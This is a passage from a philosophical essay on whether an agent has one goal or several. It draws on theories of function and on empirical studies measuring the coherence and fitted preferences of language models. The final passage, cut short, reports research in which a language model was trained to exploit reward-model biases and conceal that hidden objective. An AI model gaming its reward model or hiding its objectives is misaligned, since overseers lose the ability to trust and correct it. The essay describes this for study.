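Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies the same idea to Shah's 0/1 function, which represents any behavior as perfectly consistent. Grace argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has, not on whether an observer can describe its behavior as coherent.

For example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for access that the $5 membership already included. Perhaps the program wanted exactly that sequence of deals, or likes prices whose prime factors have a large sum. But suppose it has separate internal preferences for its user to have a membership, for a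 better membership, and for money, and weights them differently in different comparisons. Then it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to, and its behavior probably will change.

Grace also compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. In one, the couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. Both cars are stationary, but only the second contains a conflict, and Grace expects that couple to settle it eventually and drive off.

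The cars illustrate inner conflict vividly, but they are a weaker case than the two robots for separating the causal view from the prediction view. If one car will drive off and the other won't, a complete printout for each car would show the difference, so an observer who saw only parked cars didn't have enough evidence. The planner and the rule robot separate the two views because they differ internally but always behave the same way.

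Richard Ngo replied to Grace that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have one set of preferences rather than another, apart from how it behaves. He compares utility with the health points of characters in computer games. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that more is always better, and people resemble game characters in that too much damage kills them. Health points might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with the most health points would not know what to build. In Ngo's view, people who design AI systems by thinking about utility functions make a similar mistake.

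Ngo adds that Grace's own account of preferences relies on behavior. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something inside a creature counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

This describes the footnote fairly, but it may not be much of an objection. Grace's test applies to a part of the creature, so it can distinguish two creatures that behave identically. The planner's standard is a part that favors dry floors in all sorts of circumstances and through many different movements. No single part of the rule robot or the lookup robot does that. The 0/1 function isn't a part of any of the three.

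Ngo's worry is more serious for systems that nobody designed piece by piece. The manufacturer's engineers know where the planner's standard is stored because they put it there. Training produces a network of unlabelled numbers, and someone has to work out which of them, if any, make up a preference. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes to do this by intervening on a system to distinguish mechanisms that store information about a goal from the mere appearance of having one, but this test can be applied to a part only after the parts have been identified.

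### Whether the parts depend on the question

In *Functional analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins held that a part has a function only relative to an analysis of something the whole system can do. The heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen around the body. In an explanation of how the same system makes a throbbing sound, the heart's function would be to thump. This sounds wrong because hardly anyone wants the throbbing explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) similarly holds that the phenomenon to be explained determines what belongs to a mechanism.

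If so, the grouping seems to depend on the observer again. An insurer who wants to know how the rule robot prevents damage can treat its three rules as parts of one mechanism for preventing water and power damage. A technician who wants to know how it handles windows can treat the window rule as a mechanism on its own and ignore the rest. On this reasoning, if the family opened the robot's case, they would have to decide how to group the parts inside, too.

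However, Cummins also thought that some analyses explain very little. An analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' abilities are than the whole's, the more they differ in kind from the whole's, and the more the explanation depends on how the parts are organized. The analysis of the throbbing sound is weak by this standard because it explains a noise mostly by smaller noises. The insurer's analysis of the rule robot is only slightly better. Apart from the priority list, it explains how the robot deals with three kinds of trouble by saying that it has a rule for each. The planner, by contrast, deals with a leak by combining prediction, scoring and choice, none of which can deal with a leak alone. So by Cummins's standard, it is more worthwhile to treat the planner's tendencies as the work of one mechanism. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between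 proper and improper analyses.

Choosing a different question also can't make a false description of the mechanism true. The insurer can ask how the rule robot prevents damage, but a correct answer won't include a step in which the robot predicts damage, because the robot has no such step.

Another way to limit the observer's choice is to find the parts by measuring how strongly things affect one another. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, then after several hours those within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature throughout.

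Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Let *r_ij* be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* for each degree of difference. These rates are large for neighboring cubicles in the same room and below a small limit ε for cubicles in different rooms. In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough. Someone without the building's plans could work out where the rooms are from the temperatures.

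We can do the same with a robot's tendencies. Suppose a technician disturbs one of the robot's routines and measures how much the others change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented:

| | Windows | Taps | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windows** | – | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **Taps** | 0.30 | – | 0.02 |
| **Charger** | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |

The number of groups depends on ε, the strength below which we ignore a link. With ε at 0.5, the robot has three separate routines. At 0.1, windows and taps form one group and the charger another. At 0.01, there is a single group. These are the three groupings the family began with, so we can't use the measurements to choose between them.

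But the measurements exclude the other two possible groupings, since no value of ε puts windows with the charger while leaving taps out, or taps with the charger while leaving windows out. An observer can choose how finely to divide the robot's tendencies but not which ones are grouped first. In the ugly duckling theorem, by contrast, every pair is equally alike.

The choice of ε also matters less when there is a wide gap between the strong links and the weak ones. In Simon's example from chemistry, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule's atoms together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds have about 10. In a substance with only these two kinds of bond, any ε between 10 and 80 gives the same molecules. Ionic bonds usually fall in between, so some substances divide less neatly. If a robot's links were all either very strong or very weak, anyone who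 measured them would have a good reason to divide it in the same place.

In *Mechanistic Causation and Constraints*, Winning defends roughly this position about mechanisms in general, arguing that the parts depend on a perspective but the patterns in what could or would happen do not. That seems to describe the table well, because the observer measures the strengths but chooses the cut-off.

One difficulty with using near-decomposability to count goals is that not every system is nearly decomposable. Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are, because complex things evolve much faster out of stable smaller units. But he allowed that we might overlook or fail to understand the ones that aren't, and he declined to say how much of the apparent order comes from the world and how much from what we are able to see. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition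 as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains explanations of brain systems that don't work by decomposing them or by locating functions in particular parts. If some agent's tendencies all depended on each other about equally, Simon's method would give either one group or as many groups as tendencies.

The second difficulty is that parts can be tightly connected without sharing a goal. All of the rule robot's movements use the same arm and battery, so if the arm is stuck in a window, the robot can't turn off a tap. A technician who measured this would find strong links among all three rules, but it would be strange to conclude that they serve one goal, just as two people don't acquire a common goal by sharing a car. *Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) offers a general standard for good parts, based on robust explanatory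 relations across the sciences, but an arm and a battery meet that standard. The causal view needs a shared cause that represents or ranks outcomes, as the planner's standard does.

It is then unclear what the standard represents. The engineers call one of its terms "stray water", but the robot detects water by looking for shiny patches on the floor, so the term may stand for shiny patches instead. The circuits contain no labels that would settle the question, and many philosophers have turned to history for the answer.

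### What the tendencies were selected for

In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Ruth Millikan developed a more detailed theory in the 1980s, in which a thing's function depends on what earlier things of its kind did that led to more of them being produced. Philosophers call this kind of function a *selected effect*.

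On the historical version of this view, tendencies belong to the same goal if selection or training preserved them for the same effect. Suppose the manufacturer trained the rule robot by scoring it on the household's yearly repair bill, and each of its three rules survived because it lowered the bill. Then the robot has one goal, to keep repair bills down, even though nothing inside it represents a bill. Suppose also that the planner learned about water and power in separate lessons, with a separate reward for each, before it combined what it had learned into a single standard. Then, on this view, the planner has two goals. Both answers are the opposite of those reached by looking at the robots' mechanisms.

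Biologists make a similar distinction. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water during the day, mainly in response to changes in light. Wright concluded that the movement's goal is to keep the light constant and its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the advantage is more likely to be avoiding predators. In either case, the effect that explains why plankton have this tendency isn't the one that guides their movement.

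Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) gives the fullest account of how selection could unite many tendencies. Biologists often write as though an organism were an agent with a goal, as when they say that a rat kills its malformed young because it doesn't want to waste resources on them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha holds that this is justified only if the organism has a *unity of purpose*, just as explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires requires some psychological unity. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, normally the organism's own fitness. Finding food, keeping warm and attracting mates can then all count as means to that goal.

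This condition fails when there is conflict inside the organism. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a form of the X chromosome whose genes destroy all the sperm bearing a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer viable sperm than other males. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, though it harms the fly. Most of the fly's other traits promote its reproduction, so a biologist who assumed that the whole fly was pursuing one goal would misunderstand how it makes sperm.

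A parasite can have the same effect. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. By day the ant forages much like other ants. Okasha describes it as behaving as if it had two incompatible goals.

In Okasha's third case, which is imaginary, a gene makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry a copy of it. Such a gene could spread by natural selection. A biologist could explain why, but not by citing anything the mouse is "trying" to do, because killing healthy pups works against her goal of leaving offspring.

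In these cases, selection gives a clear reason for saying that an organism lacks a single goal. The genes on the fly's X chromosome benefit from something that harms the rest of its genes, however biologists describe it. Okasha adds that such conflicts are usually minor, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them.

That success makes the condition less useful for counting goals in the everyday sense. If nearly all of an animal's traits serve its fitness, nearly every animal has one goal, including a person who can't decide between a career and a large family. The condition is about when biologists may describe an organism as if it were an agent, and Okasha makes no direct connection between biological unity and the unity of a person's aims. For example, a biologist may say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead,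 but Okasha thinks the bees don't really want anything. A supporter of the historical version can answer that an animal's own learning is also part of its history, and that learning gives different people different goals. This seems right, but then evolution alone can't determine how many goals an agent has.

Cummins objected to explaining why a part is there by what it does. Some single-celled organisms have a small pump, the contractile vacuole, which removes excess water and keeps them from bursting in fresh water. Related species in the sea also have the pump, although their problem is losing too much water. Each organism has the pump because its genes specify it, whether or not the pump does any good. Cummins argued that selection can remove organisms with bad genetic plans but can't alter a plan.

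Wright and Millikan can accept this about individual organisms and still hold that selection explains why so many organisms have the plan. The objection hardly applies to reinforcement learning, in which high scores change the system that produced them. If the rule that governs taps got its present strength because using it lowered repair bills, then that effect is part of the reason this particular robot has the rule.

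### The frog and the duplicate

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them, including lead pellets in experiments. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most such things were flies, which were food. Did selection preserve the snapping for catching flies, for getting food or for catching small dark things? The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that it can't have favored one of these over the others, since frogs that did one did all three.

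This problem of granularity also affects the number of goals. Suppose a frog snaps at flies and lunges at worms. It has two goals if selection preserved the snapping for catching flies and the lunging for catching worms, but one if selection preserved both for getting food.

One reply is that some of these properties played no causal role in selection. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by letting the smallest ones fall through its holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Similarly, if flies had been just as small and dark but not nourishing, snapping at them would not have helped frogs survive. Millikan therefore held that the frog's target is food. Others say the target is the small dark thing, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect.

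Sober's distinction works well for properties that merely go together, such as being dark and being nourishing, but less well for effects in a causal chain. For example, snapping puts a fly in the frog's stomach, the fly nourishes the frog, and a nourished frog leaves more offspring. Okasha points out that if a later effect in such a chain gives an organism an advantage, so do the earlier effects that lead to it, and that picking one of them as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The number of goals depends on this choice, since picking the earliest effect gives almost every tendency a separate goal, while picking the last gives them all the single goal of leaving offspring.

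As with Simon's ε, the convention still rules out some groupings. The chains that begin with snapping and lunging meet at nourishment, and the chain that begins with the frog's mating call joins them only later, at offspring. So there is a reason to group snapping with lunging first, and no stopping point would group snapping with calling but leave out lunging. When chains cross in more complicated ways, the order may be less clear.

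The other well-known difficulty concerns things with no history. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges its molecules into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate behaves just as Davidson would have. But nothing selected or trained its tendencies, so on the historical version they have no functions, and the duplicate has no goals. Likewise, a robot that came together by accident in a scrapyard would have no goals, even if it matched the planner part for part and mopped up every leak.

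Millikan accepted this kind of consequence. Some things are what they are because of their past. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if the bank didn't issue it. The case is also less relevant to AI than it may seem, because a copy of a trained system's software has a history. Its tendencies come from what the original did in training. Only an accidental duplicate would have no goals, and even that would start to acquire a history once it began to learn.

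These replies make the historical version consistent, but they don't explain why a family should care about it. The scrapyard robot would do exactly what the planner does, and anyone predicting its behavior would attribute the same goals to it. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, accepts that selected functions lack the relevant causal power of their own, but argues that physiologists still need a notion of what a part normally does to explain how complex bodies work. A robot's history can help its owners in the same way. If they know the manufacturer trained it on repair bills, they can make a good first guess about what it will do and recognize some of its failures as malfunctions.

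*Functional Analysis and Etiology* suggests combining the approaches by adding a historical constraint to Cummins's kind of analysis. A natural way to apply this to goals is to let the mechanisms determine how many there are and let history help determine what they are goals *for*. The planner would then have one goal, and the scrapyard robot would have one goal of uncertain content. Training a system on a single score would not guarantee that it has a single goal, since the rule robot came out of such training with three separate rules.

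## Whether observers and measures of coherence agree

If a system has a privileged grouping, people who know the system well should tend to agree about how many goals it has, and good measures should agree too. The observer view gives reason to expect agreement only among people who want to know the same things. Agreement wouldn't prove that a privileged grouping exists, because people can share a mistake or a habit of thought. People might also disagree even if one exists, because they may be answering different questions. In one study, people ranked the more intelligent entities as less coherent. In another, researchers found that larger language models had more coherent preferences. These results may not conflict, because the coherence people ranked may not be the same thing as coherence of preferences.

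### A survey of sixty entities

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances for a survey. All had a PhD or were working toward one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five people, including one of the four, then sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them the hypothesis.

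*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, gives the wording of the coherence question. The question had three phrasings, which Sohl-Dickstein hoped would make it less ambiguous: how well one can explain the entity's behavior as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well the behavior fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

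Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Machine learning models also ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures with similar intelligence rankings.

The intelligence raters produced similar orderings, although a reader of the data found that only two of the five had ranked the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The coherence raters' orderings differed widely. The overall trend was still visible despite these differences, but Sohl-Dickstein warned that the raters might have understood the question differently.

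### What the raters may have disagreed about

The raters may have disagreed because the question was vague. People disagree about which of two cities is livelier, for example, because they give different weight to the same considerations. If the question of how coherent something is combines several questions, the raters could also disagree without any of them being wrong. Their disagreement is therefore not enough to show that there is no fact about how coherent an oak tree or a company is, though a supporter of the observer view could argue that it is.

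A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of Hägele and colleagues, makes a good case that the survey's phrasings of coherence describe different things. The first two suggest a system with one fairly specific goal, and by that standard a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The third is about whether a system's parts work against each other, as when someone repeatedly makes and abandons the same kind of commitment.

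Suppose Ann's only ambition is to run a marathon, but she keeps buying training plans and dropping them after a week. Bea gardens, plays chess and raises money for whales, and does well at all three. Asked who is more coherent, a rater who takes coherence to mean having a single goal may pick Ann, while one who takes it to mean not undermining yourself will pick Bea. The two raters could still agree about everything Ann and Bea do and want.

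Other readers thought that the raters had judged how easy each entity is to describe. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water wouldn't pull the lever when it needed water, but it may still seem more coherent than a rat because a simple description covers most of what it does. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar possibility, that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that people don't understand.

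A wider range of behavior could have the same effect. An amoeba can do so little that it has few chances to work against itself, whereas a person can leave a window open while the heater is on. Smarter creatures don't seem to live in more varied places, as one version of this idea claimed, since ants live in many more places than sloths do.

The trend among organizations may come from how they were chosen for the lists. A company can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither is rarely listed. Among the listed companies, the clever ones would then tend to be less single-minded, even if the two traits were unrelated among companies in general.

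A better survey could ask the three questions separately and give every rater the same detailed record of each entity's behavior. If the raters agreed on each question but the three questions produced different rankings, the original disagreement would be weak evidence about whether coherence is objective. If the raters still disagreed about a single precise question, that would support the observer view better than the 2023 results do.

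### The share of errors that varies from one attempt to the next

Hägele and colleagues replaced ratings with a measurement. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being inconsistent, so they gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. For each question *q*,

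error(*q*) = bias(*q*)² + variance(*q*).

They then define

error-incoherence = Σ variance(*q*) / Σ error(*q*), summed over all questions *q*.

The result is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its answers vary but always average out to the right one.

Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model sometimes chooses B. We can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the option chosen and a 0 for every other option, and measure errors by squared distance:

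| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

When there is only one tempting wrong answer, the error-incoherence for a question equals the proportion of right answers. The model in the last row scores 0.9 even though its wrong answers are all the same. This effect can't explain all the results, because the measure adds up variance and error over many questions before dividing variance by error, so questions that a model always gets wrong can lower the overall score. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances, but they report similar patterns with both.

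The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt.

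In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take more reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. One critic has suggested that the questions could still explain this, because for any reasoner, a long chain of plausible reasoning can end in more of the available answers than a short one can.

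The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

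The score also depends on whether one measures individual answers or averages of several. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. For the model in the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would reduce the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5.

### Rocks, random moves and a better name

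*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this definition counts a rock as extremely coherent, along with a broken program that gives the same answer to everything. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001 would hardly ever be wrong, yet its error-incoherence would be about 99.9 percent.

In the comments, another reader objects that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always makes the same move soon loses. This would make the measure misleading for many open-ended activities, including creative writing, where people often want variety. The objection doesn't undermine the results for multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows the right answer has no reason to pick at random.

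One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

A defender of the measure answered that nobody is worried about the goals of rocks. A very capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail consistently, because it can reliably pursue that goal. For example, an agent in a platform game consistently ran to the right, as it had learned to do, instead of going for the coin. So a capable system whose failures vary a great deal is less likely to have a stable wrong goal. The argument is reasonable, but varied failures are weak evidence if the system picks a goal at random at the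 start of each attempt and then pursues it competently, because its errors would vary between attempts but be consistent within each one.

The measure also has little to do with the number of goals. The planner stores a single standard and the rule robot stores three rules, but they always make the same movements, so they have the same score on any task. If both respond to each situation in exactly one way, that score is 0 on every task where they make errors. Low error-incoherence is therefore compatible with one goal, several unrelated goals or no goals.

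### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what language models say they prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

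To these choices they fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 2 and *y* has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

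This worked better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples contained a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from choosing by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

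Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

They also checked whether the utilities depended on wording by translating the questions into other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the request, relabeling the options, or putting the question after pages of unrelated code. The rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar in each case, so they are unlikely to be just a product of one particular prompt.

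The order of the options still affected some choices. When models had no clear preference, some kept choosing "A", or kept choosing "B", regardless of which outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, which made the utilities fit much better. Their interpretation is plausible, but averaging also removes an influence on the models' choices before anyone measures how consistent those choices are.

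### Whether the preferences survive other ways of asking

A more serious problem arises when a test offers no neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. Its answers ranked the countries when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but it consistently valued the lives equally when the scale had one.

The ranking may still be meaningful. Someone who sincerely believes that all lives matter equally might still favor some groups when forced to choose. But a forced choice can't distinguish a slight preference from indifference, or either of them from the preferential gap Thornley describes. One could tell indifference from a gap by offering the neutral answer and checking whether the model still chooses it after one side gains an extra life.

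Later studies have found that models rank options consistently but are also sensitive to how the options are presented. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investments, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000. But an option's position often affected choices between nearly identical options, and Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on a test of whether models treat identical portfolios alike. The models also violated the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change how a chooser compares the other two.

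The position effect can be strong enough to reverse a finding. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examines how training on different mixtures of opinions changes a model's answers. In most cases, reversing the order of the answer options reversed the direction of the measured change. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes tests of 30 models' choices between earlier and later rewards. At the time horizons used as anchors, changing the option labels made little difference for most models. In a zone between those horizons, several models became less stable, and the order of the options mattered more. According to the paper, a model whose choice flips when only the labels or the order change is "responding to surface form".

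Even when a model's choices contain no cycles, they may not come from a single ranking. Suppose it uses the ranking X, Y, Z 60 percent of the time, Y, Z, X 20 percent of the time, and Z, X, Y 20 percent of the time. It then chooses X over Y 80 percent of the time, Y over Z 80 percent of the time, and X over Z 60 percent of the time. Its majority choices fit the order X, Y, Z. But if it had one ranking and made the same kind of random errors with every option, it should choose X over Z at least 80 percent of the time, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity.

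*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of the condition in every model and dataset tested, more than any single ranking with errors of that kind could explain. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that a model's choices may reflect several rankings.

It isn't conclusive, because the errors could be larger for some options than for others, as Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows. If X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4, the model would choose X over Y about 99 percent of the time but X over Z only about 84 percent. It would then violate the condition even though it has a single ranking. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing how well they predict choices that neither was fitted to.

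The answer can also depend on how much inconsistency researchers allow. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests models on choices among seven moral principles. A model passes if a single ranking of the principles matches its choices on every pair at least a proportion λ of the time. The model with three rankings passes if λ is 0.5 and fails if λ is 0.75. Researchers have to choose λ, as they do Simon's cut-off for weak links.

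### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A person who wants something will usually try to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether this is true of language models. The study first fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent, so the earlier finding of consistent choices held up.

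They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in half the prompts and low in the other half. AI judges that weren't told which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

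The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman stressed that good performance mattered, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time. Models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful. The fitted utilities therefore predict a model's choices well but don't predict how hard it tries, at least in these tasks. Perhaps the models didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real, but the result still counts against describing their choices and their writing as pursuit of one goal, because the choices didn't help predict the quality of the writing.

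### Different quantities and real disagreements

The studies differ in what they group together, who does the grouping and what they find about larger models:

| Measure | What is grouped | By whom | Larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | Everything a rater knows or imagines about an entity | Six raters | Less coherent |
| Error-incoherence (Hägele and colleagues) | Repeated attempts at one task | Researchers, who also set the right answer | Mixed: often more consistent on easy questions, less so on some hard ones |
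| Fitted utilities (Mazeika and colleagues) | Choices between described outcomes | Researchers, who write the outcomes and fit the utilities | More consistent |

The last two rows don't contradict each other. Suppose a robot has a single standard but a faulty camera, so it often mops the wrong patch of floor at random. Its error-incoherence would be high, but its choices between outcomes could be perfectly consistent. Another robot might always choose windows over taps, taps over the charger, and the charger over windows. Its choices would form a cycle but have no variance. A language model could likewise become more consistent in its stated preferences and less consistent in its mistakes on hard problems.

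For this reason, the opposite conclusions about larger models support the observer view less than they seem to. A person's height and weight can change in opposite directions without casting doubt on either. The opposite conclusions do show that "coherence" doesn't refer to a single measurable quantity, so a claim that AI systems become more or less coherent as they grow is incomplete unless the quantity is specified.

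The results for GPT-4o with and without a neutral answer really disagree, because both are supposed to show how it values lives in different countries. If each result predicted only answers to questions in the same format, there would be no reason to call either one GPT-4o's real preference, and the observer view would be right about this case. If one result also predicted GPT-4o's behavior elsewhere, such as how it allocated aid when nobody had asked it to compare lives, that would support the prediction view.

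The trade-off view requires exchange rates that stay the same when researchers change the order of the options, allow a neutral answer or add a third option. High transitivity is some evidence for this view, but the position effects and the violations of strong stochastic transitivity suggest that many models don't yet have stable rates for everything they choose between.

Supporters of the causal view would want to know what produces the choices. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and this worked better for larger models. But activity that predicts a choice may not help cause it. The evidence for the causal view would be much stronger if changing that activity changed the model's choices under every wording and in other tasks.

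## Whether tendencies change together when one is altered

Watching a system can show which tendencies it has, but not whether they depend on one another. Altering one of them gives better evidence of that. If the robot shuts windows and turns off taps to serve one goal, training it to care less about running taps should also make it less reliable about windows. If the family gives it a new way to serve the same goal, such as a squeegee, it should start using the squeegee without being taught to.

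### What to alter and what to measure

Let *r_i* be the proportion of opportunities in which a system shows tendency *i*. An experimenter alters the system so that this rate changes by Δ*r_i*, then measures the change in another tendency, Δ*r_j*. The spillover is

*s_ij* = Δ*r_j* / Δ*r_i*.

Suppose the robot turns off 90 percent of running taps and shuts 90 percent of open windows when it rains. After the family trains it to leave taps alone, it turns off 30 percent of taps and shuts 45 percent of windows. The rate for windows fell by 45 percentage points and the rate for taps by 60, so the spillover from taps to windows is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If the two tendencies served separate goals, we would expect the spillover to be close to 0.

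The experimenter needs a control, because heavy retraining can make a system worse at everything. If an equally long course in folding towels also halved the robot's window-shutting, the spillover would be a sign of damage, not of a shared goal. A negative spillover, in which one tendency weakens and another strengthens, can also be evidence of a shared goal. If someone jams a tap, a robot whose goal is a dry floor may use taps less and buckets more, because the jam obstructs one means to that goal without changing the goal itself.

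This test can distinguish the two robots that always make the same movements. If the manufacturer weakens the rule robot's rule for taps and pipes, its window rule works as before. If the manufacturer gives stray water less weight in the planner's standard, the planner neglects taps, leaks and windows together. It still protects its charger, and chooses the charger more often when rain and the dog arrive at once. This change divides the planner's tendencies into two sets, although the planner has a single standard. A fault in the step that compares scores would disturb all its tendencies, which would suggest that they form one set.

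On the causal view, tendencies that share a mechanism should change together when someone alters that mechanism, but not when someone alters a part that serves only one of them. The historical version makes no firm prediction, since training on a single score can leave behind separate rules. The trade-off view requires only that the agent's exchange rates still fit together after the change. If an agent comes to value an hour of reading at 4 bagels instead of 2, all its trades involving reading should shift, but it can still value a walk at 2 bagels. A walk would then be worth half an hour of reading instead of a full hour.

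Defenders of the prediction view can treat the alteration as one more case to predict. "One goal with two parts" and "two goals" imply the same movements, but they may lead to different predictions about retraining, so the test could give a reason to choose between them that no printout can. The observer view is compatible with any result. Its defenders would expect different alterations to produce different groupings, with no neutral way to choose among them.

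### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

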